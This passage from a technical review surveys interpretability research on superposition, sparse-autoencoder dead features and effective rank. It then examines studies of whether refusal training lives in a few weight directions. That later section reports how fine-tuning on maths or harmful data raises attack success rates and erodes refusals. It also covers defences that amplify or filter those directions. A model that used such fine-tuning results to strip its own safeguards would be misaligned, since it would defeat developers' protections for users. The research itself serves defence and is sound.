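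A consistent comparison would use the largest overlap throughout. By Guha's fits, the best of 1,000 random sets of 32,000 vectors has a largest overlap of about 0.088, and optimisation reduces this to about 0.025. Llama's embeddings don't reach the optimised value, since the cut-off of 0.0645 is defined so that some of their pairs exceed it.

Llama's token embeddings overlap more than random vectors do. If their average similarity is close to zero, a tolerance of 0.0645 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 930 for the rescaled embedding matrix, compared with about 3,630 for random vectors. The formula gives a higher capacity for this extra overlap because it uses the measured overlap as the amount the model can tolerate.

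The estimates are also unstable. The two versions of the adjusted formula differ by a factor of more than 50 for Llama 2 7B, and both extrapolate from sets of at most 32,000 vectors. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same dimensions, but their estimates are 14 million and 6 million. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by nearly a million. Guha acknowledges that the absolute numbers are unreliable and that features may not follow the geometry of the embeddings. He recommends the measure for comparing models, but since overlap raises the measure, even those comparisons seem doubtful.

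### The entropy of autoencoder activity

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to count features other than tokens. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) run text through a model, pass a layer's activations to an autoencoder, and add up each dictionary entry's coefficients over all the text. They divide each sum by the total for all entries to get that entry's share of the activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which is the formula for effective rank with dictionary entries in place of singular values. This number can exceed the layer's width because the dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has dimensions. They measure superposition by dividing the number of effective features by the width.

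For five equally active features in a plane, the formula gives 5 effective features, or 2.5 per dimension. Bereska and colleagues interpret the number of effective features as the fewest neurons that could carry the features without interference, but it can be lower than that when some features are more active than others. If one of the five features accounts for 90% of the activity and the others for 2.5% each, the number of effective features is 1.6. That is 0.8 per dimension, which counts as no superposition, even though the five features still share two dimensions and would need five to avoid all interference.

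The measure can also be too high. Suppose a layer's only dimension represents sentiment as a positive or negative number. The autoencoder's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two entries pointing in opposite directions. If both are equally active, the measure comes out as two features in one dimension. If we accepted positive and negative sentiment as two separate features, every ordinary signed quantity would count as superposition.

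Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons at different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values from the toy models' weights, then measured again using autoencoders trained on the activations. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that the measure ranks toy models well. However, the correlation could be high even if the absolute counts were wrong.

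The same study also tested the sum of squared singular values divided by the width. This measure worked almost perfectly on the true feature matrices, with a correlation of 0.99. On the autoencoders' weights, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the true values were between 1 and 4. The penalty on large coefficients changes the lengths of the learned directions, and this measure depends on those lengths.

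Another risk is that a larger dictionary divides the same features more finely, raising the count. In a small network with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on coefficients was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with identical settings.

The measure doesn't find superposition in every model, which counts in its favour. It was tested on small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some of which a program called Tracr had compiled from human-readable code. As these models were compressed into fewer dimensions, the number of effective features fell to match the width, and then accuracy collapsed. The ratio of effective features to dimensions did not rise above about 1. This fits the theory that superposition needs sparse features,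 because these tasks use most of their features on every input.

The count also changed clearly during training and between training methods. In a network learning modular addition, it dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, much as effective rank falls during grokking. Training image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs as much as doubled the count on easy tasks and cut it by as much as 60% on hard ones. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to such inputs, this training should have lowered the count on easy tasks too.

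They measured only one language model, Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, using existing autoencoders with 32,768 entries each. For the MLP in layer 1, about 21,000 entries were active at least once, and these counted as 5,600 effective features, or 11 per dimension. Elsewhere, the paper inconsistently puts the peak for this layer at 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. The MLPs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final drop.

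### Eigenvalues of the covariance

Bereska and colleagues use an autoencoder rather than the entropy of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, because a layer with m dimensions has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. An effective count based on them can never exceed m, however many features the layer represents. A count based on the singular values of the layer's weights has the same limit.

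They extend the argument to the covariance of the autoencoder's coefficients, but it doesn't generally hold there because the ReLU can raise the rank. In the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, h is a single number, but the coefficients ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) have a covariance matrix of rank 2.

However, a rank above the width would not prove that the layer has extra features. If we apply a hundred ReLUs with different biases to one continuously varying number, their outputs generally have a covariance matrix of rank 100. Any measure that uses an autoencoder needs a control that separates the model's features from artifacts of the method.

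### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, provide a control of this kind. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
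- one with only the embedding and unembedding matrices left as trained
- the model as it was before any training

They also ran the trained model on meaningless input, by drawing a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

They then scored 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder. A language model read text that activated an entry and wrote an explanation of the entry. Using only that explanation, it had to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were ones that activated the entry. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for meaningless input were close to chance. The scores for trained and random weights differed more in the smallest models. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random weights.

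Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse, since any given word appears rarely. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder can find the features almost as easily as before.

Random networks may also create the appearance of superposition. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise, which contains no sparse features, through a random MLP. Autoencoders could then reconstruct the output with nearly as few active entries as when the input had real features in superposition. The researchers did not determine which of these effects matters more in transformers.

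Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores did not reflect. They measured how widely the activity of each autoencoder entry was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, while in random models most entries continued to respond to one token or a few.

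The Pythia-70M profile has no such baseline, so we don't know how many of the 5,600 effective features would also appear in a random network. The number could well be above 512, the model's width. A random network can have superposition too, since its embedding matrix assigns directions to about 50,000 tokens in 512 dimensions, and an autoencoder may recover many of them. If the number is above 512, we could infer little about what the model has learned from a count above the width.

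Subtracting the random network's count would only partly help, because training might replace thousands of features for single tokens with thousands of abstract ones, leaving the total unchanged. The earlier finding that autoencoders with nearly random directions score close to fully trained ones suggests a second baseline, which applies an untrained dictionary to the trained model.

### What a certified count would require

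A test for superposition needs a definition that a network might not meet. Shi and colleagues require that every feature in a set overlap with another and that a single decoder recover all of them to a stated accuracy. They define the packing degree as the size of the largest set that meets both conditions, divided by the width. For two rare features that share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder if it must explain more than half of each feature's variance.

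The token embeddings of a language model pass this test very easily because only one token is present at each position. Even 32,000 different unit vectors arranged around a circle would pass, given enough numerical precision. Each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with every other, so a threshold just below 1 identifies the token. The test is harder to pass in a middle layer, where many features are active at once.

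To certify superposition there, researchers would need labels for more than 512 distinct properties of the text for a layer as narrow as Pythia-70M's, and more than 4,096 for a layer in Llama 3 8B. They would have to recover all of these properties on new text with one type of decoder, chosen in advance. The properties would also have to vary independently enough that the decoder couldn't infer some from others.

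Even then, the features might be readable without being used. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that a suitable random one-layer MLP, if wide enough, makes the AND of every pair of its sparse input features linearly readable. A thousand input features form 499,500 pairs, so a network that has learned nothing could have hundreds of thousands of readable features. To count the features a model uses, researchers would also have to change each one and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

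None of the methods above meets this standard, so none of them shows that a middle layer of a language model holds more learned features than it has dimensions. Many such layers very likely do, given the millions of interpretable directions that autoencoders have found in Claude 3 Sonnet. But a few hundred confirmed directions would fit in a wide layer without superposition, and researchers have yet to confirm thousands in one layer against a random baseline.

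## Can effective rank improve the search for features?

To confirm thousands of features in one layer, researchers need a dictionary whose entries respond to the layer's activations. In some layers, most entries never respond. Although researchers can't determine the number of features from a spectrum, the effective rank of the activations helps predict which layers will have this problem, and it has led to a simple change in training that prevents much of it.

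### The dimension of attention outputs

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues measured the effective rank of activations in models from several families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. They recorded 10 million activation vectors at each location, subtracted the mean and applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to the singular values. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs, which are the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream, and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

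Two other measurements in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B agree:

| | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank, as a share of the width | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues kept only the part of each activation along the strongest singular directions and measured the model's prediction loss. Recovery is 0% at the loss with the whole activation set to zero and 100% at the model's original loss. The attention output needed about 1,600 of its 4,096 directions, while the residual stream needed almost all of its directions, even though its target was easier in absolute terms. Removing the stream raises the loss far more than removing one attention output, so the last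 1% of recovery is a larger amount of loss for the stream.

The effective rank of attention outputs varied little across five separate samples of text, with a mean of 2,523 and a standard deviation of 0.4. However, the contrast with the residual stream is less consistent than the paper suggests. On computer code, the residual stream in the middle of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 2,000, below the attention output's 2,410. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream was also lower on ordinary text, at 990 compared with 1,122 for the attention output. In both cases, the attention output still had a lower effective rank than the MLP output.

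### The role of the output matrix

An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one vector and multiplies it by the output matrix. The variance of the result along any direction equals the variance of the head outputs along the matching input direction, times the square of the factor by which the matrix stretches that direction. Wang and colleagues computed both quantities for every singular direction of the attention output. Among the strongest directions, the spectrum followed the variance of the head outputs. The drop among the weakest came mainly from the output matrix, which shrinks those directions. This division is partly arbitrary, since rescaling can move unevenness between the value and output matrices without changing the effective rank of the attention output.

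They suggest that this happens because heads overlap. Llama's 32 heads write 128 dimensions each, which adds up to exactly the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so they can fill it only if no two heads write to the same direction. The conference abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* states more firmly that overlap is the cause. The dimension count shows that overlap would lower the rank, but not that it explains the size of the measured drop.

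The shapes of the matrices may partly explain the gap between attention and MLP outputs. If the head outputs varied equally in all directions, an untrained square output matrix would give an effective rank of about 80% of the width. An untrained down-projection, which has many more inputs than outputs, would give about 96%. Staats and colleagues found no singular values outside the random range in the output matrix of another layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so that matrix may shrink its weak directions about as much as a random one would. The 60% should therefore be compared with the effective rank in an untrained model rather than with 100%.

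### Dead features

A dead feature is a dictionary entry that never activates. In practice, researchers have to choose how long to wait, and Wang and colleagues call an entry dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. An entry that activates on one token in 100 million would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

The autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token, usually 50, and set the rest to zero. An entry whose coefficient is never among the largest doesn't affect the reconstruction, so training doesn't update it, but it still takes up memory and computation.

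In a public collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, dead features were most common where effective rank was lowest: in the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. Wang and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders with different settings. With 32,768 entries, the percentages of dead features were:

| Activations | Effective rank | 32 active per token | 64 active | 128 active |
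| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 90.3 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 79.9 | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 39.0 |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Attention outputs always had far more dead features than the residual stream at the same layer, but effective rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ in effective rank by less than 1%, yet with 32 active entries, 45.7% of the features were dead in one layer's dictionary and 0.3% in the other's.

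An extreme case shows how a low effective rank could produce dead entries. Suppose all the activations lay on a single line through the origin. Each entry's coefficient would be the token's position on the line times a number fixed for that entry. The same 50 entries would then have the largest coefficients for every token on one side of the origin, and another 50 would for every token on the other side. At the start of training, the other 32,668 entries would not activate for any token. Attention outputs are far from this extreme, and Wang and colleagues say that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

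*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides better causal evidence, because its experiments change the spectrum directly. In one layer of Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, gradually evening out the variances of the activations steadily reduced the number of dead features. Making all the variances equal (whitening) left no dead features at the start of training in any model tested.

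### Starting the dictionary inside the active subspace

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, active subspace initialisation, changes only the starting values of the autoencoder:

1. Record a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Compute their singular directions and keep the strongest ones, usually 768 of the 4,096.
3. Draw random dictionary directions as usual, then remove the part of each that lies outside the space spanned by those 768.
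4. Give each entry the same direction for reading activations as for rebuilding them.
5. Train normally. The entries can leave the subspace if that improves the reconstruction.

They tested this on the attention output of layer 15, using a dictionary with 32,768 entries, 50 of them active per token. An average of 16,144 entries died with the standard initialization and only 4 with the new one. An older remedy, which adds a loss term that trains inactive entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed, left 55 dead. Training went worse when they initialized the dictionary in a random subspace than when they used no subspace, so the gain comes from choosing the directions that the activations occupy.

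The gain in reconstruction was much smaller. Reactivating about 16,000 dead entries reduced the squared error by 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317 of the activations' variance. The new dictionary's entries were also no easier to interpret. In a blind rating of 50 entries from each dictionary, 17 from the new one and 18 from the standard one showed a clear pattern without exceptions.

Effective rank showed which layers needed this treatment, but Wang and colleagues found the number 768 by trying different values. Anything from 256 to 2,048 worked, all below the layer's effective rank of about 2,500. The fixed choice worked better at some layers than at others. At layer 7, 5,308 entries still died, compared with 98 under the extra loss term. On the residual stream, where effective rank is high, the new start made little difference.

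The method also loses its advantage under training schedules that let many entries activate at first and tighten the limit later, because the entries drift out of the subspace during the loose phase. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, the method does not meaningfully reduce dead features when one direction carries nearly all the variance. The chosen subspace then still contains that direction, so the same few entries keep activating.

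### The contribution of the optimiser

In Wang and colleagues' most striking result, the new initialisation and a different optimiser together cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of about a million entries.

The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. If an entry stays inactive for a long time, its averages become out of date. When it next activates, it may receive an update of the wrong size and never activate again. SparseAdam updates an entry and its running averages only when the entry is active.

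At 32,768 entries, every run used ordinary Adam, so the new start alone explains the fall from 16,144 dead entries to 4. At a million entries, the new start alone still beat the standard one, but it left more dead entries than the extra loss term. Only combining the new start with SparseAdam brought the share of dead entries below 1%. Even without SparseAdam, the new start gave a better reconstruction than the extra loss term, which suggests that many of the entries revived by the extra term contributed little to the reconstruction.

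### Dictionary size and rare features

These results don't show how large a dictionary should be. The attention output of layer 15 has an effective rank of about 2,500 regardless of the dictionary trained on it. With the standard initialization and 64 active entries per token, about 9,600 entries stayed alive in a dictionary of 16,384, 14,900 in one of 32,768 and 21,300 in one of 65,536. With the new initialization and SparseAdam, nearly a million stayed alive. The number of live entries depends mostly on the dictionary's size and how well the researchers trained it.

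More worryingly, the method might make rare features harder to find. Singular directions are ordered by variance, and a rare feature adds little variance even when it is strong. A feature that appears on one token in a million with strength 10 adds about 0.0001. One that appears on a tenth of tokens with strength 1 adds 0.09, or 900 times as much. If the rare feature has its own direction, that direction could easily fall outside the top 768, and no entry could initially respond to it.

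Wang and colleagues found that only 8 of about 25,500 live entries in the dictionary with the new start had a cosine above 0.1 with the weak subspace, compared with 6 of about 10,400 after the standard start. The reconstruction error within that subspace was nearly the same for both. The new start therefore did not make things worse by these measures, but neither dictionary found features there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak directions may contain no features of their own, or that the signal may be too small for an autoencoder to learn. One could test this by adding an artificial rare feature along a weak direction and checking whether each dictionary finds it.

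### Queries and keys

Queries and keys also vary mostly within a subspace. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, ran Qwen3-0.6B on text and counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in each head. Queries and keys have 128 dimensions, but 50 to 60 directions were typically enough, with keys needing slightly fewer than queries. Vectors that varied equally in all directions would need 116. They call this measure effective rank, but it is based on an energy threshold.

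Such a head still benefits from having more than 64 dimensions. When Xie and colleagues trained the model from scratch with 64-dimensional queries and keys, its perplexity rose from 4.66 to 6.03. Another version kept all 128 dimensions but used only the 16 largest entries of each query and key, and its perplexity was 4.81. Each token needs few dimensions, but different tokens need different ones, as expected if the heads use sparse features. The 90% threshold doesn't reveal this because it pools all the tokens.

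### Changes during training

The effective rank of activations also changes a lot during training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked it across checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, mainly using the last layer's activation at the last token of each text. They applied the entropy formula to squared singular values, so their numbers aren't comparable with the 60% and 90% above.

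The loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but effective rank went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it dropped quickly while the learning rate was still rising.
- **Expansion:** it then grew by a factor of two to three. Over the same period, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data.
- **Compression:** it fell again, while accuracy on factual questions that depend on longer context rose sharply.

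Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model. All three appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. When either condition was missing, effective rank rose and then levelled off.

The researchers also followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Effective rank rose when the model learned from example responses and again when it learned which of two responses people preferred. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After this stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. This fits the idea that its answers had become less varied. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

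Effective rank can rise without a model gaining features. In the earlier example, two features give an activation matrix with singular values 8 and 2, and the squared version of effective rank is 1.25. If the weaker feature became four times as strong, both singular values would be 8 and the effective rank would rise to 2, but the model would still have the same two features.

Weak directions can still matter after effective rank falls. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 97% to 15.5%, which is worse than guessing. Removing the strongest directions had little effect.

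### How stable are estimates of feature dimensionality?

Once researchers have a dictionary, they may want to calculate how much of a dimension each feature has, or how many of the true features the dictionary contains. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) shows that small changes can overturn both results. Its experiments use toy models rather than language models, and artificial data in which the true features are known.

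Fractional dimensionality has a problem with very short feature vectors. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1 however short its vector is, so a vector of length 0.001 counts as a full dimension. But the score drops to 0 when the length reaches zero. Tajfar and Tajfar prove that the measure jumps only when a vector shrinks to zero and some direction is perpendicular to all the other vectors.

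Ignoring short vectors creates a different problem. In toy models with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the fractional dimensionalities should add up to about 30, and without a cut-off their total was within 0.3% of that. When the researchers ignored vectors shorter than 0.2, the total for one model fell 24.8% short, which made the rule appear to fail.

Their solution is to add a small positive number λ to the formula:

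Dᵢ = ‖fᵢ‖⁴ / (Σⱼ (fᵢ · fⱼ)² + λ‖fᵢ‖²).

With λ = 0.01, a perpendicular feature of length 1 scores 0.99 and one of length 0.001 scores about 0.0001, with a smooth transition between them. They also prove a limit on how fast the score can change. If the largest singular value of the difference between two feature matrices is h, no feature's score differs by more than

h × (3√3/(8√λ) + R/(4λ)),

where R is the larger of the two matrices' own largest singular values. With λ = 0.01 and R = 1, a change of size 0.001 moves a score by at most about 0.03.

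A drawback of the smoothing is that it also requires choosing λ. The total stayed above 85% of the width in all 12 toy models when λ was between 0.1% and 10% of the frame operator's average eigenvalue. At 30%, it fell to about 77%, which would reverse the conclusion. Random directions would also pass the 85% test, with a total of about 93% of the width.

Counts of recovered features were even less stable. Tajfar and Tajfar trained small autoencoders on artificial data with 384 known features, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine of at least 0.927 with it. Across three random seeds, 55% of the features were recovered in some runs but not in all. Between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the average share of recovered features fell from 67% to 27%, but the average cosine between a feature and its best match fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. Many features had moved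 from just above the threshold to just below it.

Averaging the best cosines avoids the threshold, and this average differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds at the end of training. But it describes the whole dictionary, so it can't show whether a particular feature is in it. Tajfar and Tajfar derived conditions under which a feature counted as recovered in one dictionary must also be recovered in another. These conditions were never wrong, but they didn't guarantee that any feature would be recovered across seeds, or even between two checkpoints of the same run. The entries near a feature typically moved by about 20° between checkpoints, while most features were within 5° of the threshold.

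## Is safety behaviour confined to a few directions in the weights?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can easily weaken it. For example, a model fine-tuned on arithmetic problems can start answering requests it used to refuse. Several research groups think safety training changes the weights mainly along a few singular directions. If they are right, developers could find those directions, then monitor and protect them during later training, without needing a list of the model's features.

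The matrix to examine is the weight difference, which is the weights after safety training minus the weights before it. Its singular values can differ considerably from those of the weights themselves.

### Restoring refusals with six directions

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that safety behaviour is confined to a few directions in the weights. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training on between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs of better and worse responses, then sent it 100 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. The attack success rate, the share of requests that received a fully harmful answer, was 0 or 1%.

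Next they added only the largest k singular components of each weight difference to the original weights. For the model with the most safety training, six components per matrix brought the attack success rate to within a percentage point of the fully trained model's. For the other models they tested, including versions of Mistral-7B, three were enough. Perin and colleagues call this number the effective rank, but it is a threshold in the model's behaviour, unrelated to Roy and Vetterli's formula.

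The weight difference is far from rank 6. Based on the averages Perin and colleagues report, its top 10 directions hold about 15% of the sum of squared singular values, and its top 500 hold about 65%. In a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the figures would be 1% and 37%. The spectrum is therefore more concentrated than a random matrix's, but most of the change lies outside the few directions that restore refusals.

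### Erosion or dilution

Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths problems and measured how much of the total change since the original weights still lay along the top safety directions. For the top 10, this share fell from about 15% to 5% in the model with the most safety training, and from 19% to 3% in the model with the least. The attack success rate rose to 15% in the model with the most safety training. For the other, the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% in different places. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the top directions.

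The share can also fall when nothing along those directions has changed, because fine-tuning makes the total change larger. Suppose fine-tuning adds an unrelated random update whose squared size is x² times that of the safety update. If the top directions held a share s before, and they make up a fraction c of all the directions, their new share is about

(s + x²c)/(1 + x²).

With x² = 2.1, this simple formula reproduces the measurements for the model with the most safety training almost exactly:

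| Top directions | Share before fine-tuning | Measured share after | Share after adding an unrelated update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| 500 | 65% | 28% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 57% | 57% |

For the model with the least safety training, x² = 5 fits nearly as well. Its safety update was presumably smaller, so the same maths training outweighed it by more. This would explain why models with a bigger drop in the share also lost more of their safety, even if no particular directions were eroded. The calculation treats averages over many matrices as if they described a single one, so it can't rule out some erosion. But it means that a falling share is poor evidence that fine-tuning has eroded the safety directions.

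### Strengthening the top directions

The remedy in *LoX* makes sense on either account. Before releasing the model, the developer adds the top components of the safety update again, scaled by a factor such as 1.25. This requires no training. In the Llama model with the most safety training, it cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0% after fine-tuning on maths problems, from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on one set of general instructions, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples. Maths accuracy barely changed, from 37.1% to 36.5%.

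Amplifying a few directions worked better than amplifying the whole weight difference by the same factor, which made the model produce nonsense. This is good evidence that the top directions are especially important for refusing. But they also affect other behaviour, since amplifying just six lowered the model's helpfulness before any fine-tuning from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale.

The benefit was also uneven. In the Llama model with less safety training, the attack success rate on one test rose from 69% to 81%. In Mistral-7B, the rate after fine-tuning on another set of general instructions fell only from 69% to 66%.

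### A subspace perpendicular to general ability

If safety directions were perpendicular to the ones a model uses for everything else, training could change them without damaging the model's other abilities. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* that LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common training method, achieves this. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices. The researcher chooses the update's rank in advance, and in this paper it was usually 8.

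Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on about 4,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the Llama model, training with LoRA cut the attack success rate on a set of disguised requests from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data cut the attack success rate to 0.05%, but lowered the MMLU score to 9.3%. Models trained this way often refused harmless questions.

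To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the top eight input directions of each update with the top eight of the original weight matrix. They measured similarity as the largest inner product between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. In the most similar matrices, this score was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 when they trained all the weights.

A score below 0.1 is close to chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random directions is typically about 0.016, and the largest across all the comparisons in a model of this size would be about 0.06. LoRA also normally starts from random input directions, so a low score may partly reflect how training began. The eight directions compared are a tiny part of what the original matrix responds to. A square matrix of full rank responds to every input direction, so no update can be perpendicular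 to all of them. The directions left out may matter too, since small singular values can be important after fine-tuning.

The study also does not show that safety needs only a few directions, because the low rank is imposed by LoRA. The updates had exactly as many non-negligible singular values as the LoRA rank, whether Mou and colleagues set it to 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20.

Two other comparisons are more persuasive. LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but it changed the model's activations less on harmless requests and more on disguised harmful ones. LoRA training on 4,000 examples about finance or computer code also damaged general performance more than LoRA training on refusals did, and the input directions of the finance and code updates were more similar to those of the original weights. All three updates used the same method, so the difference must come from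 the data. Safety training seems to interfere less than some other kinds of training, at least in this one model.

### Separating the useful part of a safety update

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, went further and tried to extract the part of a weight difference that makes a model safer. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training against disguised harmful requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but its other abilities suffered badly. They then took a subspace from the model's layer outputs on 128 harmful prompts and their refusals, and added only the part of the weight difference that lay inside it:

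| Model | Harmful requests refused | Following precise instructions | Reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 87% | 81.7 | 68.3 |
| With the whole safety update | 98% | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| With the part inside the subspace | 98% | 81.9 | 68.5 |

An existing method that discards part of the weight difference without using such a subspace did not repair most of the damage, so the choice of directions mattered.

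This is the strongest evidence here that safety can be separated from general ability, but it concerns only one particular change to the weights. Moving the weights in a certain way along these directions makes the model refuse more without making it worse at other things. To freeze or filter the directions safely, a developer would also need evidence that other kinds of training don't change them, which this experiment doesn't provide.

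### Top directions and random ones

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that safety behaviour is confined to a few directions in the weights. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in weights between the base model and the version its developer released after alignment training. They also trained some of the base models on safe responses only, to get a weight difference more specific to safety.

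They then fine-tuned the aligned models separately on 20,000 maths problems and on harmful responses. From each fine-tuning update, they kept only the part whose output directions lay among the top singular directions of the alignment update. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment update and with directions from a random matrix.

Harmful training used the top directions no more than maths training did, which suggests that these directions are not specific to safety. They held no more of either fine-tuning update than the same number of random directions did. This fits the dilution account of the *LoX* measurements, in which fine-tuning mostly adds changes unrelated to the safety update.

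However, the same amount of change had more effect along the top directions. The table shows the effects when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. They took the random directions from a random matrix, and a judge model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths gain, top quarter | Maths gain, random quarter | Maths gain, whole update | Harm increase, top quarter | Harm increase, random quarter | Harm increase, whole update |
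| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 points | 4 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 3 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 2 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. They think any change along these directions has a large effect on the model.

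The two smallest models fit this well. In the three larger ones, the advantage of the top directions is clear for harmful training and small or absent for maths. The top directions may matter more for safety than for maths, even if they matter for both. But this isn't firm evidence, because accuracy and harmfulness are on different scales and a one-point difference in accuracy could easily be noise.

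Overlap is also likely in this test because the developers' alignment training teaches much more than refusing, including how to follow instructions, so its top directions probably aren't about safety alone. The researchers' own safety-only training avoids this problem, but its effect was weak. In Llama 2 7B it reduced the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's training had reached 1.74. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B with a different method of safety training, which makes it less likely that the first result was specific to one method.

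### Filtering a mixed dataset

In a more realistic case, a customer's training data is mostly harmless. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions, to see whether the models would lose the harmful behaviour but keep their maths ability.

Removing directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. In Llama 2 7B, the mixture had raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. Filtering out half the directions left accuracy at 25 or 26% and harmfulness between 2.09 and 2.15, whether the researchers chose the directions by singular value or at random. Across the models, removing top directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness by about as much. A developer could get nearly the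 same result by shrinking the update.

In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed level throughout, and the models refused only about 3 to 6% of harmless prompts. So they weren't becoming less harmful by becoming incoherent or by refusing prompts indiscriminately. When the researchers filtered one layer at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, no layer separated safety from maths.

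### Overlap between updates

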